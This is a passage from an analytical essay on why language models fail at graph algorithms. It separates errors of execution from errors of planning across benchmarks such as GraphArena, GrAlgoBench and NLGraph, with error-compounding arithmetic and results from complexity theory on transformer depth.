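GPT-4o, which had no such training, did far worse. When allowed to reason before answering, it got 12.5% of intermediate breadth-first steps right on 5-node graphs and 8.9% on 15-node graphs. On Dijkstra's algorithm, the figures were 28.7% and 0.8%. These scores probably understate what it could do, because the prompt doesn't define a step. The expected answer in Taylor and colleagues' breadth-first example leaves out the starting node. A model that takes "all known reachable nodes" to mean every node the search will reach would also get the early steps wrong.

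GPT-4o's other scores fit this explanation. On 5 nodes, its breadth-first accuracy rises from 12.5% to 30.3% when the average includes the final step, so it must have got that step right much more often than the earlier ones. The final step needs little search on larger graphs. A random graph of 15 nodes with half its possible edges has less than a 1 in 900 chance of being disconnected, so the correct final answer is almost always the set of all nodes.

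One MAGMA result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mainly lose track of the state. Taylor and colleagues trained some models with extra hints at each step. For breadth-first search, the hints gave the current queue, the node just removed from it and that node's unvisited neighbours, which is most of the work of the step. Accuracy on the intermediate steps fell. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the models are sensitive to additional information.

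### How errors add up

When nobody corrects the model between steps, errors accumulate as they do in copying a list of edges. If the model gets each of $n$ independent checks right with probability $p$, it gets them all right with probability $p^n$.

In an undirected graph, a complete breadth-first search looks at every edge twice, once from each end. A graph with 270 edges therefore needs about 540 checks. That is a realistic size, since a random graph of 28 nodes with an edge probability of 0.7, both within the range of NLGraph's hard connectivity problems, has 265 edges on average. At two levels of accuracy per check, the chance of a flawless search is

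$$0.99^{540} \approx 0.004 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{540} \approx 0.58$$

An error rate of one in 100 makes success almost impossible, and one in 1,000 gives slightly better than even odds. GPT-4 was about 99.4% accurate per edge when it rewrote long edge lists as neighbour lists, which would give it a 3% chance of success.

This calculation is too pessimistic for dense graphs because it treats every check as essential. In a connected graph of 28 nodes, only 27 of the 540 checks find a new node. The other 513 lead to nodes the search has already visited, so missing one does no harm. If only the 27 discoveries mattered, a model with 99% accuracy per check would succeed 76% of the time instead of 0.4%. The true figure lies between the two. The search can still reach a missed node through another edge, but a model can also invent edges or put visited nodes back in the queue. In a long chain, however,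 the search fails if the model misses any one edge in the direction of travel.

### Testing the sum on stated procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing the formula. The researchers gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures with every step stated, along with two starting numbers. Each step computes a new value from two earlier ones, for example "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model has to report the last value. The benchmark has 55,000 problems, with procedures of 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models got 63% of the 5-step procedures right and 20% of the 95-step ones.

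If errors were constant and independent, the 5-step result would fix the accuracy per step:

$$p = 0.63^{1/5} \approx 0.912 \qquad\qquad p^{95} = 0.63^{19} \approx 0.00015$$

The predicted accuracy at 95 steps is about 0.015%, but the observed accuracy is 20%, more than 1,000 times higher. Working backwards from 20% gives an accuracy of 98.3% per step, which predicts 92% at 5 steps instead of the observed 63%.

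Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. Across the whole benchmark, Mistral 7B scored 1.5% and gpt-oss-120b scored 60.0%. Models that nearly always fail pull down the average at every length, while at 95 steps almost all the correct answers come from the stronger models. Suppose that a third of all attempts fail whatever the length, and that the rest have 98.7% accuracy per step. The averages would then be 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95, which match the observed results. Two free numbers can always fit two results, so this isn't evidence that the models divide this way, but it shows that the averages are compatible with a constant error rate within each group.

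Missing answers explain little of the gap between predicted and observed accuracy. Outputs in which the marking script could find no answer made up 28.8% of the failures at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95 steps. Leaving them out raises the predicted accuracy at 95 steps to about 0.13%, but it also raises the observed accuracy to about 31%.

The formula does better on the steps themselves. For the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues measured the share of steps completed before the first error. It was 88.8% for 5-step procedures and 28.4% for 95-step ones. With constant accuracy $p$, the expected share is

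$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i$$

A per-step accuracy of $p \approx 0.961$ matches the 5-step result and predicts about 25% at 95 steps, close to the observed 28.4%. But at that accuracy only about 2% of the long procedures would be free of errors, yet 20% of the answers were right. Models must therefore sometimes reach the right answer despite errors in some steps.

Some errors don't affect the final answer. In one procedure that Panda and colleagues print, the sixth value is never used again, so a mistake there can't change the result. Seven of the ten models reached a correct answer despite a wrong step on 12% to 20% of all problems. This is partly due to strict marking, since a step counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 1%, Mistral's model Magistral completed 85.1% of the steps before its first error, up from 51.7%.

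Other long procedures have a shortcut. In the simplest sets, each step combines the previous value with the second input. When every operation is an addition, the 95-step procedure adds the same number 95 times, so a model that notices this can compute $x + 95y$ directly. Only 5 of the 55 problem sets are of this kind, so they could account for at most 9 of the 20 points if all the sets count equally.

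The error rate isn't constant, either. Using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. Accuracy also fell from 32.4% when steps used only the previous value and the second input to 22.1% when they could use values from seven steps back. Breadth-first search also requires the model to look back, because a node may stay in the queue for a long time before the model has to return to it. These effects should make accuracy on long procedures lower than the formula predicts, so they can't explain why the observed accuracy is higher.

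The 20% figure does not apply directly to graphs. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, which can produce astronomically large values that don't arise in a graph search. When all values in a procedure stayed below 100, accuracy still fell with length, but only from 59.6% for 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% for 85 to 95 steps.

The best models also did much better on easy numbers. On procedures with inputs between 0 and 1, where each step used only the previous value and the second input, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 96.8% correct across all lengths and across addition and mixed operations. It got every step right in 99.3% of them. Its average over the whole benchmark was 56.6%. So at least one open model could follow a stated procedure of up to 95 steps almost without error when the arithmetic was simple.

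The instructions may also have lowered some scores. They tell the model to show every step but also to output only the answer, an ambiguity Panda and colleagues acknowledge. Only 15.5% of gpt-oss-120b's answers showed intermediate values.

### Supplying the algorithm to reasoning models

The best-known evidence that models can't follow a stated algorithm comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain number.

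The researchers then included pseudocode for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides along a line. Shojaee and colleagues argue that carrying out a given algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one, so the models must have trouble with execution itself.

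The fall to zero is less mysterious than it looks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right, a mistake every 200 moves, would have these chances of success:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's actual results were similar. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and failed with nine. An algorithm in the prompt would help only if it reduced mistakes per move. If the models had already learned the algorithm, which is a textbook example, repeating it in the prompt would add little.

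A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything, though, because it would not make the first mistake come earlier in a longer puzzle. In some attempts at the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve disks it went wrong before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply their strategies inconsistently.

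According to *CoreThink*, a company's technical report (Vaghasiya, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2025), two published replies criticised the experiment's design, mainly because some puzzles had no solution and some answers were cut off at the token limit. Vaghasiya and colleagues add that models still collapsed on the fair, solvable puzzles, but they give no data for this.

The unsolvable puzzles were in River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution, and often made their first illegal move around move 4. That failure isn't due to length, but it isn't evidence about following an algorithm either, because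 the prompt for this puzzle didn't include one.

Shojaee and colleagues are right that token limits don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. The prompt asked for the full list of moves both in the model's reasoning and in its answer. At roughly eight tokens per move, a puzzle with eight disks needs about 4,000 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 of 255. The revised version leaves out puzzles with more than twelve disks, but twelve may still be too many. Writing 4,095 moves twice takes about 65,500 tokens at the same rate, so a model that followed the instructions could have run out of space.

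Another objection was that models choose tokens with some randomness, so a long answer is likely to contain an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 without this randomness. It failed at eight disks, one fewer than before, so random choices were not the main cause of its mistakes.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used Checker Jumping to answer the objection that models had simply memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. Checker Jumping is less familiar, so a supplied algorithm should have helped if the models could follow one. But the supplied pseudocode is a backtracking search, which tries every possible move from each position and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that followed it faithfully would have to explore many wrong sequences and keep track of all of them, which is much more work than writing down the 24 moves that solve the puzzle with four checkers of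 each colour. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode produces the correct moves directly, so it is the only one of the two that tests whether a model can carry out a fixed list of steps.

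## Planning an algorithm

In Panda and colleagues' tests, the prompt spelled out every step of the procedure. An ordinary graph question doesn't include a procedure, so the model must first plan an algorithm, which means choosing or designing one. Planning is different from following the algorithm and from search, which some algorithms perform when they run.

A new question about the seven-node graph can require a different algorithm even when the edges stay the same. Breadth-first search is the standard way to find the route from A to G with the fewest edges. It can't be used to find the longest route in the graph, because it finds the shortest way to each node. A solver who notices that the graph has no cycles can sort the nodes topologically and work out the longest route to each one in a single pass. That method would fail if the graph had cycles, and no fast exact method is known for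 that case.

A model's accuracy $A$ on a task combines three chances:

$$A = q \cdot r \cdot e$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the model picks a suitable procedure, $r$ the chance that it then reads the graph correctly, and $e$ the chance that it then carries out the procedure without a fatal mistake. An accuracy score gives only the product of the three. To learn anything about $q$, an experiment has to hold $r$ and $e$ steady or have a computer read the graph and carry out the procedure.

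### The argument that models can't plan

Tang and colleagues built GraphArena partly to test planning. They conclude that models do well at "direct algorithmic reasoning" and struggle with "meta algorithmic planning". Set out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. To solve a graph problem, a model must choose a procedure and carry it out.
2. For a polynomial-time task such as shortest distance, the procedure is standard, so the score mostly reflects how well the model carries it out.
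3. For an NP-complete task, no known procedure is both fast and exact, so the model also has to analyse the problem and select a method.
4. Models score much lower on NP-complete tasks than on polynomial-time ones.
5. Therefore models are weak at selecting a method.

If this is right, it would also explain why CoT helps so little. A worked example shows how to run one procedure on one graph but not how to choose that procedure, so a model that is bad at choosing would learn little from it.

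The scores do fall steeply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models in the study, had these results:

| Outcome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polynomial, small | Polynomial, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.2 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| Valid but not the best | 4.3 | 11.8 | 26.6 | 44.7 |
| Invalid | 13.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 47.0 |

No other model scored above 6.3% on the large NP-complete problems. Tang and colleagues report that models usually resorted to greedy methods on these problems. A greedy method takes the best-looking option at each step and never revises earlier choices, for instance by always flying to the nearest airport not yet visited. It quickly gives a valid answer, but often not the best one.

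Greedy methods could account for the 44.7% of answers that were valid but inferior. They are a poor explanation for the 47.0% that were invalid, because a greedy method that follows the rules at each step ends with a valid answer. In those cases, the model more likely misread the graph or lost track of the rules.

### How well models ran the greedy methods

Tang and colleagues also compared the models with ordinary programs, including a greedy one. On travelling salesman problems with 4 to 9 airports, GPT-4o's tour was as good as the greedy program's 49.0% of the time, better 23.6% and worse 27.4%. With 10 to 20 airports, it was as good 4.2% of the time, better 18.8% and worse 77.0%. If GPT-4o had run the same greedy method without mistakes, its tour would have been as good almost every time. It may have started from a different airport, which can change the tour, but that alone shouldn't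 make its tour worse four times as often as better. Invalid tours explain little of the gap, since they made up about 13% of its answers on the large problems. Mistakes in carrying out the greedy method are a more likely cause.

The maximum independent set task is to find the largest group of nodes with no edge between any two of them. On the 500 small graphs for this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the greedy program on 68.0% and lost on the other 32.0%. None of the ten models beat the program on more than two of these graphs. The program was probably optimal on nearly all of them, since some model would surely have beaten it more often if it had often missed the best answer. Falling back on a greedy method was therefore a good plan here, but the models still lost to the program on about a third of the graphs or more.

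### NP-complete tasks also take far more work

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two groups of tasks differ mainly in planning. NP-complete tasks also take far more steps to execute, so a model could choose the right algorithm and still fail.

The travelling salesman problem shows how large the difference is. A standard exact method, dynamic programming over subsets, stores the shortest way to visit each possible group of airports and end at each member of the group. For $n$ airports it has to consider about

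$$(n-1)(n-2)\,2^{\,n-3}$$

extensions of a partial route. That is about 9,200 for 10 airports and about 45 million for 20. By comparison, no graph in GraphArena's shortest-distance task has more than 209 edges, so a full breadth-first search needs at most 418 edge checks. A model that got 99.9% of steps right would finish 418 steps without error 66% of the time, and 9,200 steps about once in 10,000 attempts.

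Dynamic programming is therefore a bad plan at this size for a model that has to write out every step as text, and a greedy method is a sensible one. Using a greedy method is weak evidence that the model couldn't produce a better algorithm.

Polynomial-time tasks aren't always easier for language models than NP-complete ones, and which task is harder can depend on the model. Graph diameter is a polynomial-time task with a textbook solution, and maximum clique is NP-complete. GraphArena uses the same range of graph sizes for both. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o-mini did better on clique, solving 53.2% of the small problems and 6.4% of the large ones, compared with 33.4% and 1.6% for diameter. DeepSeek-V3 did better on diameter, solving 85.0% of the small problems and 44.8% of the large ones, compared with 75.4% and 29.0% for clique.

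Repeated attempts don't clearly separate the two explanations. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 16 tries at large problems and had a checker keep the best answer. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 1.4% of the time on large independent-set problems, so if its failures were independent slips, it should find the answer within 16 tries about 20% of the time. Instead, accuracy improved only on simpler tasks such as connected components. That suggests a missing plan, but accuracy on diameter, which has a standard algorithm, didn't improve much either.

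### Handing the execution to a solver

Sprague and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving the same plan to different executors. Their plans are formal specifications of the question. In one of their examples, from GSM8K, Courtney says there are 48 people, and Kelly says that number is 20% too high. The plan is a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and execution is doing the division, which gives 40.

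They compared five settings on two sets of arithmetic problems and two of logic problems:

| Setting | Who plans | Who executes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | nobody, in writing | the model, at once |
| CoT | the model, as it goes | the model, step by step |
| Plan, then direct answer | the model, in code or logic | the model, at once |
| Plan, then CoT | the model, in code or logic | the model, step by step |
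| Plan, then tool | the model, in code or logic | a Python interpreter or a logic solver |

On many datasets and models, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the improvement over answering directly. Models needed to trace the steps in writing to get the rest, and the external tool beat both kinds of written tracing in most settings. These results suggest that planning is not the main difficulty. Sprague and colleagues describe CoT as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver.

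It is uncertain how far this carries over to graphs. None of the four datasets contains graph problems, and the specification often leaves out the algorithm. In the logic problems, the model writes down what must be true, and the solver's own algorithm determines how to search. The equivalent for the seven-node graph would be a single library call for the shortest path from A to G, with the planning already done by the library's programmers. The experiment shows that models can specify problems well enough for a tool to solve them, which is easier than designing a method.

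### Counting errors in GrAlgoBench

GrAlgoBench tests execution and selection on graph problems themselves. Zhang and colleagues, the 2026 team that compared text formats for Qwen3-32B, took 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 nodes from real networks such as London's streets, Wikipedia's links and airline routes. There are nine tasks, with 50 graphs for each task at each of six sizes. The tasks fall into three classes according to the method that models use on them:

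| Class | Method | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | list all the candidates | highest degree, heaviest triangle, maximum clique |
| Exploration | search, and go back at dead ends | root-to-leaf paths above a given weight, nodes within *k* edges, diameter |
| Intuition | greedy choices | largest *k*-core, minimum spanning tree, node with the fewest others in range |

A *k*-core is a group of nodes that each have at least *k* neighbours within the group. A minimum spanning tree, which Prim's algorithm finds, is the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all the nodes.

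To find out why models failed, Zhang and colleagues split wrong responses into sections and had OpenAI's o3-mini label the errors in each one. The error types were choosing an unsuitable or inefficient algorithm, making a mistake while running one, misremembering the graph, and repeating oneself. Three postgraduates with programming contest experience checked a subset and agreed with the labels.

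Execution errors made up 35.3% of Qwen3-32B's errors on exploration tasks and 48.6% on intuition tasks, while algorithm selection errors made up only 5.5% and 5.7%. The most common execution errors were updating the state wrongly and leaving out nodes or edges. Having to update the state correctly and include every relevant node and edge is also what makes a single step of breadth-first search hard.

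Repetition made up another 37.7% of the errors on exploration tasks, but it isn't in itself a reason for a wrong answer. Of the remaining errors, selection accounts for about 9%, execution for about 57%, and misremembering the graph for most of the rest.

These figures probably understate how often planning is the problem. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks on which the models' choice of algorithm was relatively unambiguous, which removes many of the problems where a model might choose badly. Execution errors also have more chances to be counted, because a model chooses its method once or twice in a response but executes it over many sections. One answer can contribute a single selection error or a dozen execution errors. And o3-mini had a list of correct algorithms for each task, which exists only because the tasks are familiar.

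Some scores are evidence against the idea that NP-complete tasks are hard because they require planning. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, a majority vote over eight answers from Qwen3-32B was right on 76% of maximum-clique problems, but on only 46% of *k*-core problems and 30% of minimum-spanning-tree problems. Maximum clique is the only NP-hard task of the three, and the *k*-core can be found simply by repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than *k* neighbours. But GrAlgoBench requires only the size of the clique, which is a small whole number in sparse graphs like these, so a model may sometimes guess it.

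### Writing code instead of steps

Zhang and colleagues also let three models write and run programs for three of the nine tasks. The table gives accuracy by majority vote on the largest graphs, which have 121 to 160 nodes. The first figure in each cell is for reasoning in text and the second for code.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest triangle | 42.2 → 88.0 | 83.3 → 88.0 | 70.0 → 99.0 |
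| Nodes within *k* edges | 10.0 → 96.7 | 33.3 → 100 | 13.3 → 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 0 → 84.0 | 0 → 90.0 | 0 → 100 |

When a computer runs the program, $e$ is close to 1, so accuracy can't be much higher than $q$, the chance of choosing a suitable method. All three models therefore chose a suitable method for the minimum spanning tree at least 84% of the time, yet in text they never got the answer right. Almost all of the failure came from carrying out the method or keeping track of the graph while doing so. Reading the graph once wasn't much of an obstacle either, since the models had to copy its edges into their programs, and graphs of this size had about 400 edges on average.

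These tasks are easy to plan because each has a standard algorithm, and Python libraries already contain several of them, so a model needs only to recognise the problem. A model might also choose a different method when it knows a computer will do the work. The comparison provides little evidence of what a model would do with an unfamiliar problem.

### Handing over only the bookkeeping

Code does the whole search for the model. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) tested tools that leave the model to decide which way to go and when to turn back. The models were tested on ten mazes, each a 10-by-10 grid with half its cells walled off and a path of at least 15 steps from start to goal. In one condition, the model saw the whole maze as text. In the other, it explored with a tool that listed the open cells next to a given cell and marked that cell as visited, and a second tool checked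 whether the visited cells formed a connected path.

With the maze in the prompt, GPT-4.1 solved one of the ten and GPT-4.1-mini none, but both solved all ten with the tools. GPT-4o went from one to six and GPT-4o-mini from none to eight, while GPT-4.1-nano solved none either way. So most of these models could direct a search when the tools looked up neighbours and kept track of visited positions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved every maze without tools.

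The tools may also have made the steering easier. Each cell came with its straight-line distance to the goal, a strong hint. GPT-4.1 needed only about 21 tool calls per maze, so it can't have taken many wrong turns. Ten mazes per model is a small sample. The jump from one to ten is too large to be luck, but GPT-4o's jump from one to six could have been noticeably smaller or larger with other mazes.

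### Why code barely helped on GraphArena

GraphArena's own code test seems to contradict GrAlgoBench. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write and run programs, its accuracy on the large NP-complete tasks rose only from 6.3% to 7.9%. With 3,000 problems, that gain is probably real, but it is tiny. The full set of outcomes shows where the programs failed:

| Outcome, GPT-4o | Small polynomial, text | Small polynomial, code | Large NP-complete, text | Large NP-complete, code |
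|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.9 | 62.7 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Valid but not the best | 7.7 | 9.0 | 47.1 | 38.9 |
| Invalid | 13.4 | 18.9 | 43.6 | 35.4 |
| No usable answer | 2.0 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 17.8 |

On the small polynomial-time tasks, GPT-4o did worse with code than without it. These tasks, such as finding the shortest path in a graph of at most 19 nodes, are too simple for planning to be the reason. Tang and colleagues blame errors in extracting the graph from the text and in writing the code. The nodes in GraphArena's polynomial-time tasks have names, such as author names or the titles of encyclopedia entries, and the model had to copy all of them into the program correctly. More than a third of programs went wrong on these easiest problems, so the same kinds of errors must have lowered accuracy considerably on the large ones.

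On the large NP-complete tasks, 38.9% of answers were valid but not the best. An exact algorithm returns such an answer only if it has the wrong graph, and on the small polynomial tasks, wrong graphs and faulty code together led to such answers only 9.0% of the time. Many of the programs therefore probably used greedy or other approximate methods, even though a computer could have found the exact answer. This is a planning failure, because a greedy method is reasonable for a model that has to write everything out but a poor choice for a program dealing with 20 airports.

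Another 17.8% of attempts gave no usable answer. Some of the programs may have crashed, and others may have started checking every possible tour and never finished. Checking all tours of 20 airports means comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, while dynamic programming needs 45 million updates. Both methods are exact, but only dynamic programming is practical. When a computer executes the algorithm, choosing the right one becomes the main difficulty.

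### Simple-RTC: design first, then code

Simple-RTC, short for Simple-Reasoning-Then-Coding, gets much more out of code. It is the method that *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* proposes, and it has four steps:

1. **Formatting.** A model rewrites the question as a general problem without the particular graph, and specifies the form of the input and output.
2. **Extracting.** A model writes a program that pulls the graph out of the original text using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text of a given form.
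3. **Reasoning.** A model reads the general problem, designs an algorithm and writes it as pseudocode.
4. **Coding.** A model turns the pseudocode into Python, and the computer runs it on the extracted graph.

On nine of GraphArena's ten tasks (all but graph edit distance), GPT-4o-mini solved 35.1% of the problems in text, and Simple-RTC solved 97.5%. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 95.2% on the large travelling salesman problems, with the dynamic programming method described above, and from 1.6% to 100% on the largest diameter problems. Simple-RTC's only clear weakness was finding the largest structure that two molecules share, where it solved 68.6% of the large problems.

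Simple-RTC differed from GraphArena's code test in several ways. Regular expressions did the copying, the designer's prompt no longer contained pages of node names, and one program could serve every problem of the same type. The results don't show how much each change contributed, but those of GraphTeam, a multi-agent system that also uses GPT-4o-mini and runs code, offer a clue. GraphTeam solved 98.0% of the small common-neighbour problems and 6.0% of the large ones. The same algorithm works at both sizes, so the system must have been losing or garbling the larger graphs. But it solved none of the travelling salesman problems at either size, which looks more like a failure to find a workable method.

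If Simple-RTC reused its programs, as it is designed to, its 97.5% on the 9,000 problems in the nine tasks comes from only about nine algorithms. These algorithms are also all for well-known textbook problems.

### Which model designs the algorithms

The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, designed the algorithms itself. The result would be most striking if it had. In describing the experiments, the paper names GPT-4o-mini as Simple-RTC's base model, and in discussing GraphArena, it credits the gain to letting GPT-4o-mini design algorithms. But in describing the method, it says that the reasoning step uses "powerful reasoning models" and gives GPT-4o-mini as an example of the cheaper model for the coding step.

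The reported costs suggest that Simple-RTC used a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini at least some of the time. On NLGraph, Simple-RTC cost about 2.6 cents per problem when it wrote its programs from scratch, while GPT-4o cost about 1.1 cents answering in text. OpenAI charged roughly one-seventeenth as much per token for GPT-4o-mini as for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o-mini alone would have had to process about 40 times as many tokens as GPT-4o to cost that much. This is unlikely because Simple-RTC used only four short prompts and took 24 seconds per problem, compared with GPT-4o's 10.

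The 97.5% is good evidence that some language model of early 2025 could plan algorithms for GraphArena's tasks, and weaker evidence that GPT-4o-mini could. When answering in text, models scored low on the NP-complete tasks mostly because they had no computer to carry out a good plan.

### Problems without a textbook answer

Recognising a famous problem is the easiest kind of planning. The Simple-RTC paper tests a harder kind with GraphAlgorithm, a benchmark of 239 graph problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis, with 3,041 test cases. The problems require variations on known algorithms or new ones, and few can be solved directly by a library function.

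In one of the problems, the solver is given a large tree (a connected graph without cycles) and has to find the largest connected part of it that could be built from segments on a line. Each segment is a node, and two nodes are joined whenever their segments overlap. The solver isn't told which algorithm to use. To plan one, the solver first has to work out which trees can be built this way.

Suppose that a node has three neighbours. Their segments all overlap the node's own segment but not each other, so one of the three lies between the other two, entirely inside the node's segment. Anything that overlaps this middle segment also overlaps the node's segment. The middle neighbour therefore can't have any other neighbours, because each one would create an extra edge. The possible trees are those with a central path to which every other node is attached directly. A part built around a path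 $P$ that includes all the neighbours of its nodes has

$$2 + \sum_{v \in P} (\deg(v) - 1)$$

nodes, where $\deg(v)$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. The problem has now become finding the path with the largest sum, which one depth-first pass over the tree can do. The execution is routine, and nearly all the difficulty lies in getting to that point.

On GraphAlgorithm, GPT-4o-mini solved 14.3% of the problems in text and Simple-RTC solved 33.7%. GraphTeam, which depends on library functions and a store of past solutions, solved 8.7%, and GraphWiz, which was trained on nine standard graph tasks, solved none. Simple-RTC reached 97.5% on GraphArena with the same help with reading and execution, so most of the drop to 33.7% must come from designing the algorithm and writing a more complicated program.

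The researchers then changed only the model that designs the algorithms, keeping the same models for extraction and coding. OpenAI's o3-mini (at its high reasoning setting) and DeepSeek-R1 did significantly better than GPT-4o-mini in that role. So at least some of the remaining failures were planning failures, and models trained to reason made fewer of them. This is the strongest evidence for a planning gap in any of these studies. However, the stronger models may instead have seen more of the contest problems in training, since contest sites publish the problems and often the solutions.

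Familiarity may matter even for standard tasks. Zhang and colleagues noticed that on GrAlgoBench, models often did better on diameter than on counting the nodes within *k* edges, although diameter requires much more computation. They suggest that this is because classic problems appear more often in training data. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, QwQ-32B got at least one of eight answers right on 87% of the diameter problems and 63% of the node-counting ones. But by majority vote, it did worse on diameter, scoring 37% against 43% on node counting. A diameter is a small whole number, so a model can guess it by luck in eight tries, and this may explain the pattern without any effect of training data.

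### Choosing between methods

Real problems also arrive mixed together, with no label for the kind of method they need. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoPilot*, tested this with a system that separates the choice of method from the rest of the work. The system can reason in text, write a program, or use one of three solvers. One solver satisfies logical constraints, another finds sequences of actions, and the third optimizes a linear expression.

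The solvers work only if someone states the problem in their language. The maximum clique, for example, becomes a problem for the third solver by giving each node $v$ a variable $x_v$ that is 1 if the node is in the clique and 0 if not:

$$\max \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_u + x_v \leq 1 \ \text{ for every pair } u, v \text{ not joined by an edge}$$

Choosing the solver and writing this formulation are separate skills, and AlgoPilot trains a separate model for each. The first model picks the method, and the second drafts the formulation if one is needed. An unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then writes the solution. On 2,220 test problems from 13 benchmarks, AlgoPilot averaged 72.9% over five categories, compared with 38.4% for Qwen3-8B alone.

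Hao and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed or replaced:

| Who chooses the method | No drafted formulation | With drafted formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to think about it first | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| The trained chooser | 45.7 | 72.9 |
| The best choice in hindsight | 55.5 | 84.5 |

Qwen3-8B scored 36.1% when asked to think about the approach first, slightly worse than its 38.4% without the prompt. So prompting this model to reason didn't make it plan well, much as CoT prompts did little on many graph tasks. The trained chooser added 9.6 points without a drafted formulation and 27.6 points with one. Small models evidently choose methods badly when the problems are mixed, which is unexpected given GrAlgoBench's low rate of selection errors. The bottom row is too optimistic as a target because the winning method for each problem was picked after the results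 were known, and some of those wins are luck.

More than half of the overall gain comes from one category, problems that call for a sequence of actions, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% and AlgoPilot 91.5%. Choosing the best method in hindsight, without a formulation, would have reached only 11.0% on these problems. The model mostly could not write the problem in the solver's language, and without that, knowing which solver to use helped little. In the other four categories, the average rose from 48.0% to 68.2%.

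On 432 problems from ten domains that the system had not trained on, AlgoPilot scored 73.3%, and Qwen3-8B, prompted to think about its approach, scored 66.2%. Again, AlgoPilot's lead came from the problems about sequences of actions (99.1% compared with 0.0%). Qwen3-8B did slightly better on logical constraints and optimisation, and clearly better on programming (92.0% compared with 85.1%). Hao and colleagues found that AlgoPilot had chosen a method outside the problem's original category in only 22.4% of its failures. Although their own measurements show that this category isn't always the best choice, most of the mistakes on unfamiliar problems probably came after the choice of method, in stating the problem or solving it.

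## What written steps let a transformer compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, gives a reason to expect large gains from chain-of-thought prompting on graph problems. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that run a fixed number of layers for each token. Theorists have proved that written steps let transformers solve problems, such as deciding whether two nodes are connected, that they very probably can't solve in a direct answer. But the proofs apply to steps that carry out a search, and a prompted model may write something quite different.

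### Layers and hops

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and a small network then transforms the result. All positions do this at the same time, so one result can build on another only in a later layer. A 32-layer model therefore has 32 rounds of sequential computation before it produces a token, regardless of the graph's size. Each written token adds another pass through the stack, which can use everything written so far, so a chain of 100 tokens gives the same model up to 3,200 rounds.

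One layer can do more than follow one edge. If the model has stored, for each node, the set of nodes within two edges, the next layer can combine A's set with the sets of the nodes it contains, which extends A's reach to four edges. The reach can double with every layer, or triple in the construction that Ye and colleagues use. In the seven-node graph, two doublings are enough to link A to G.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with $d$ layers can solve connectivity on any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes. That is 64 nodes for 32 layers and about a billion for 80. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and it uses some attention to later tokens, which a language model can't do.

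### Connectivity with and without written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but graphs can be any size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, because of this, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

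TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, up to some fixed power of that length, but the number of layers stays the same. Many processors working together can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds.

Connectivity probably isn't one of them. The relevant classes are nested:

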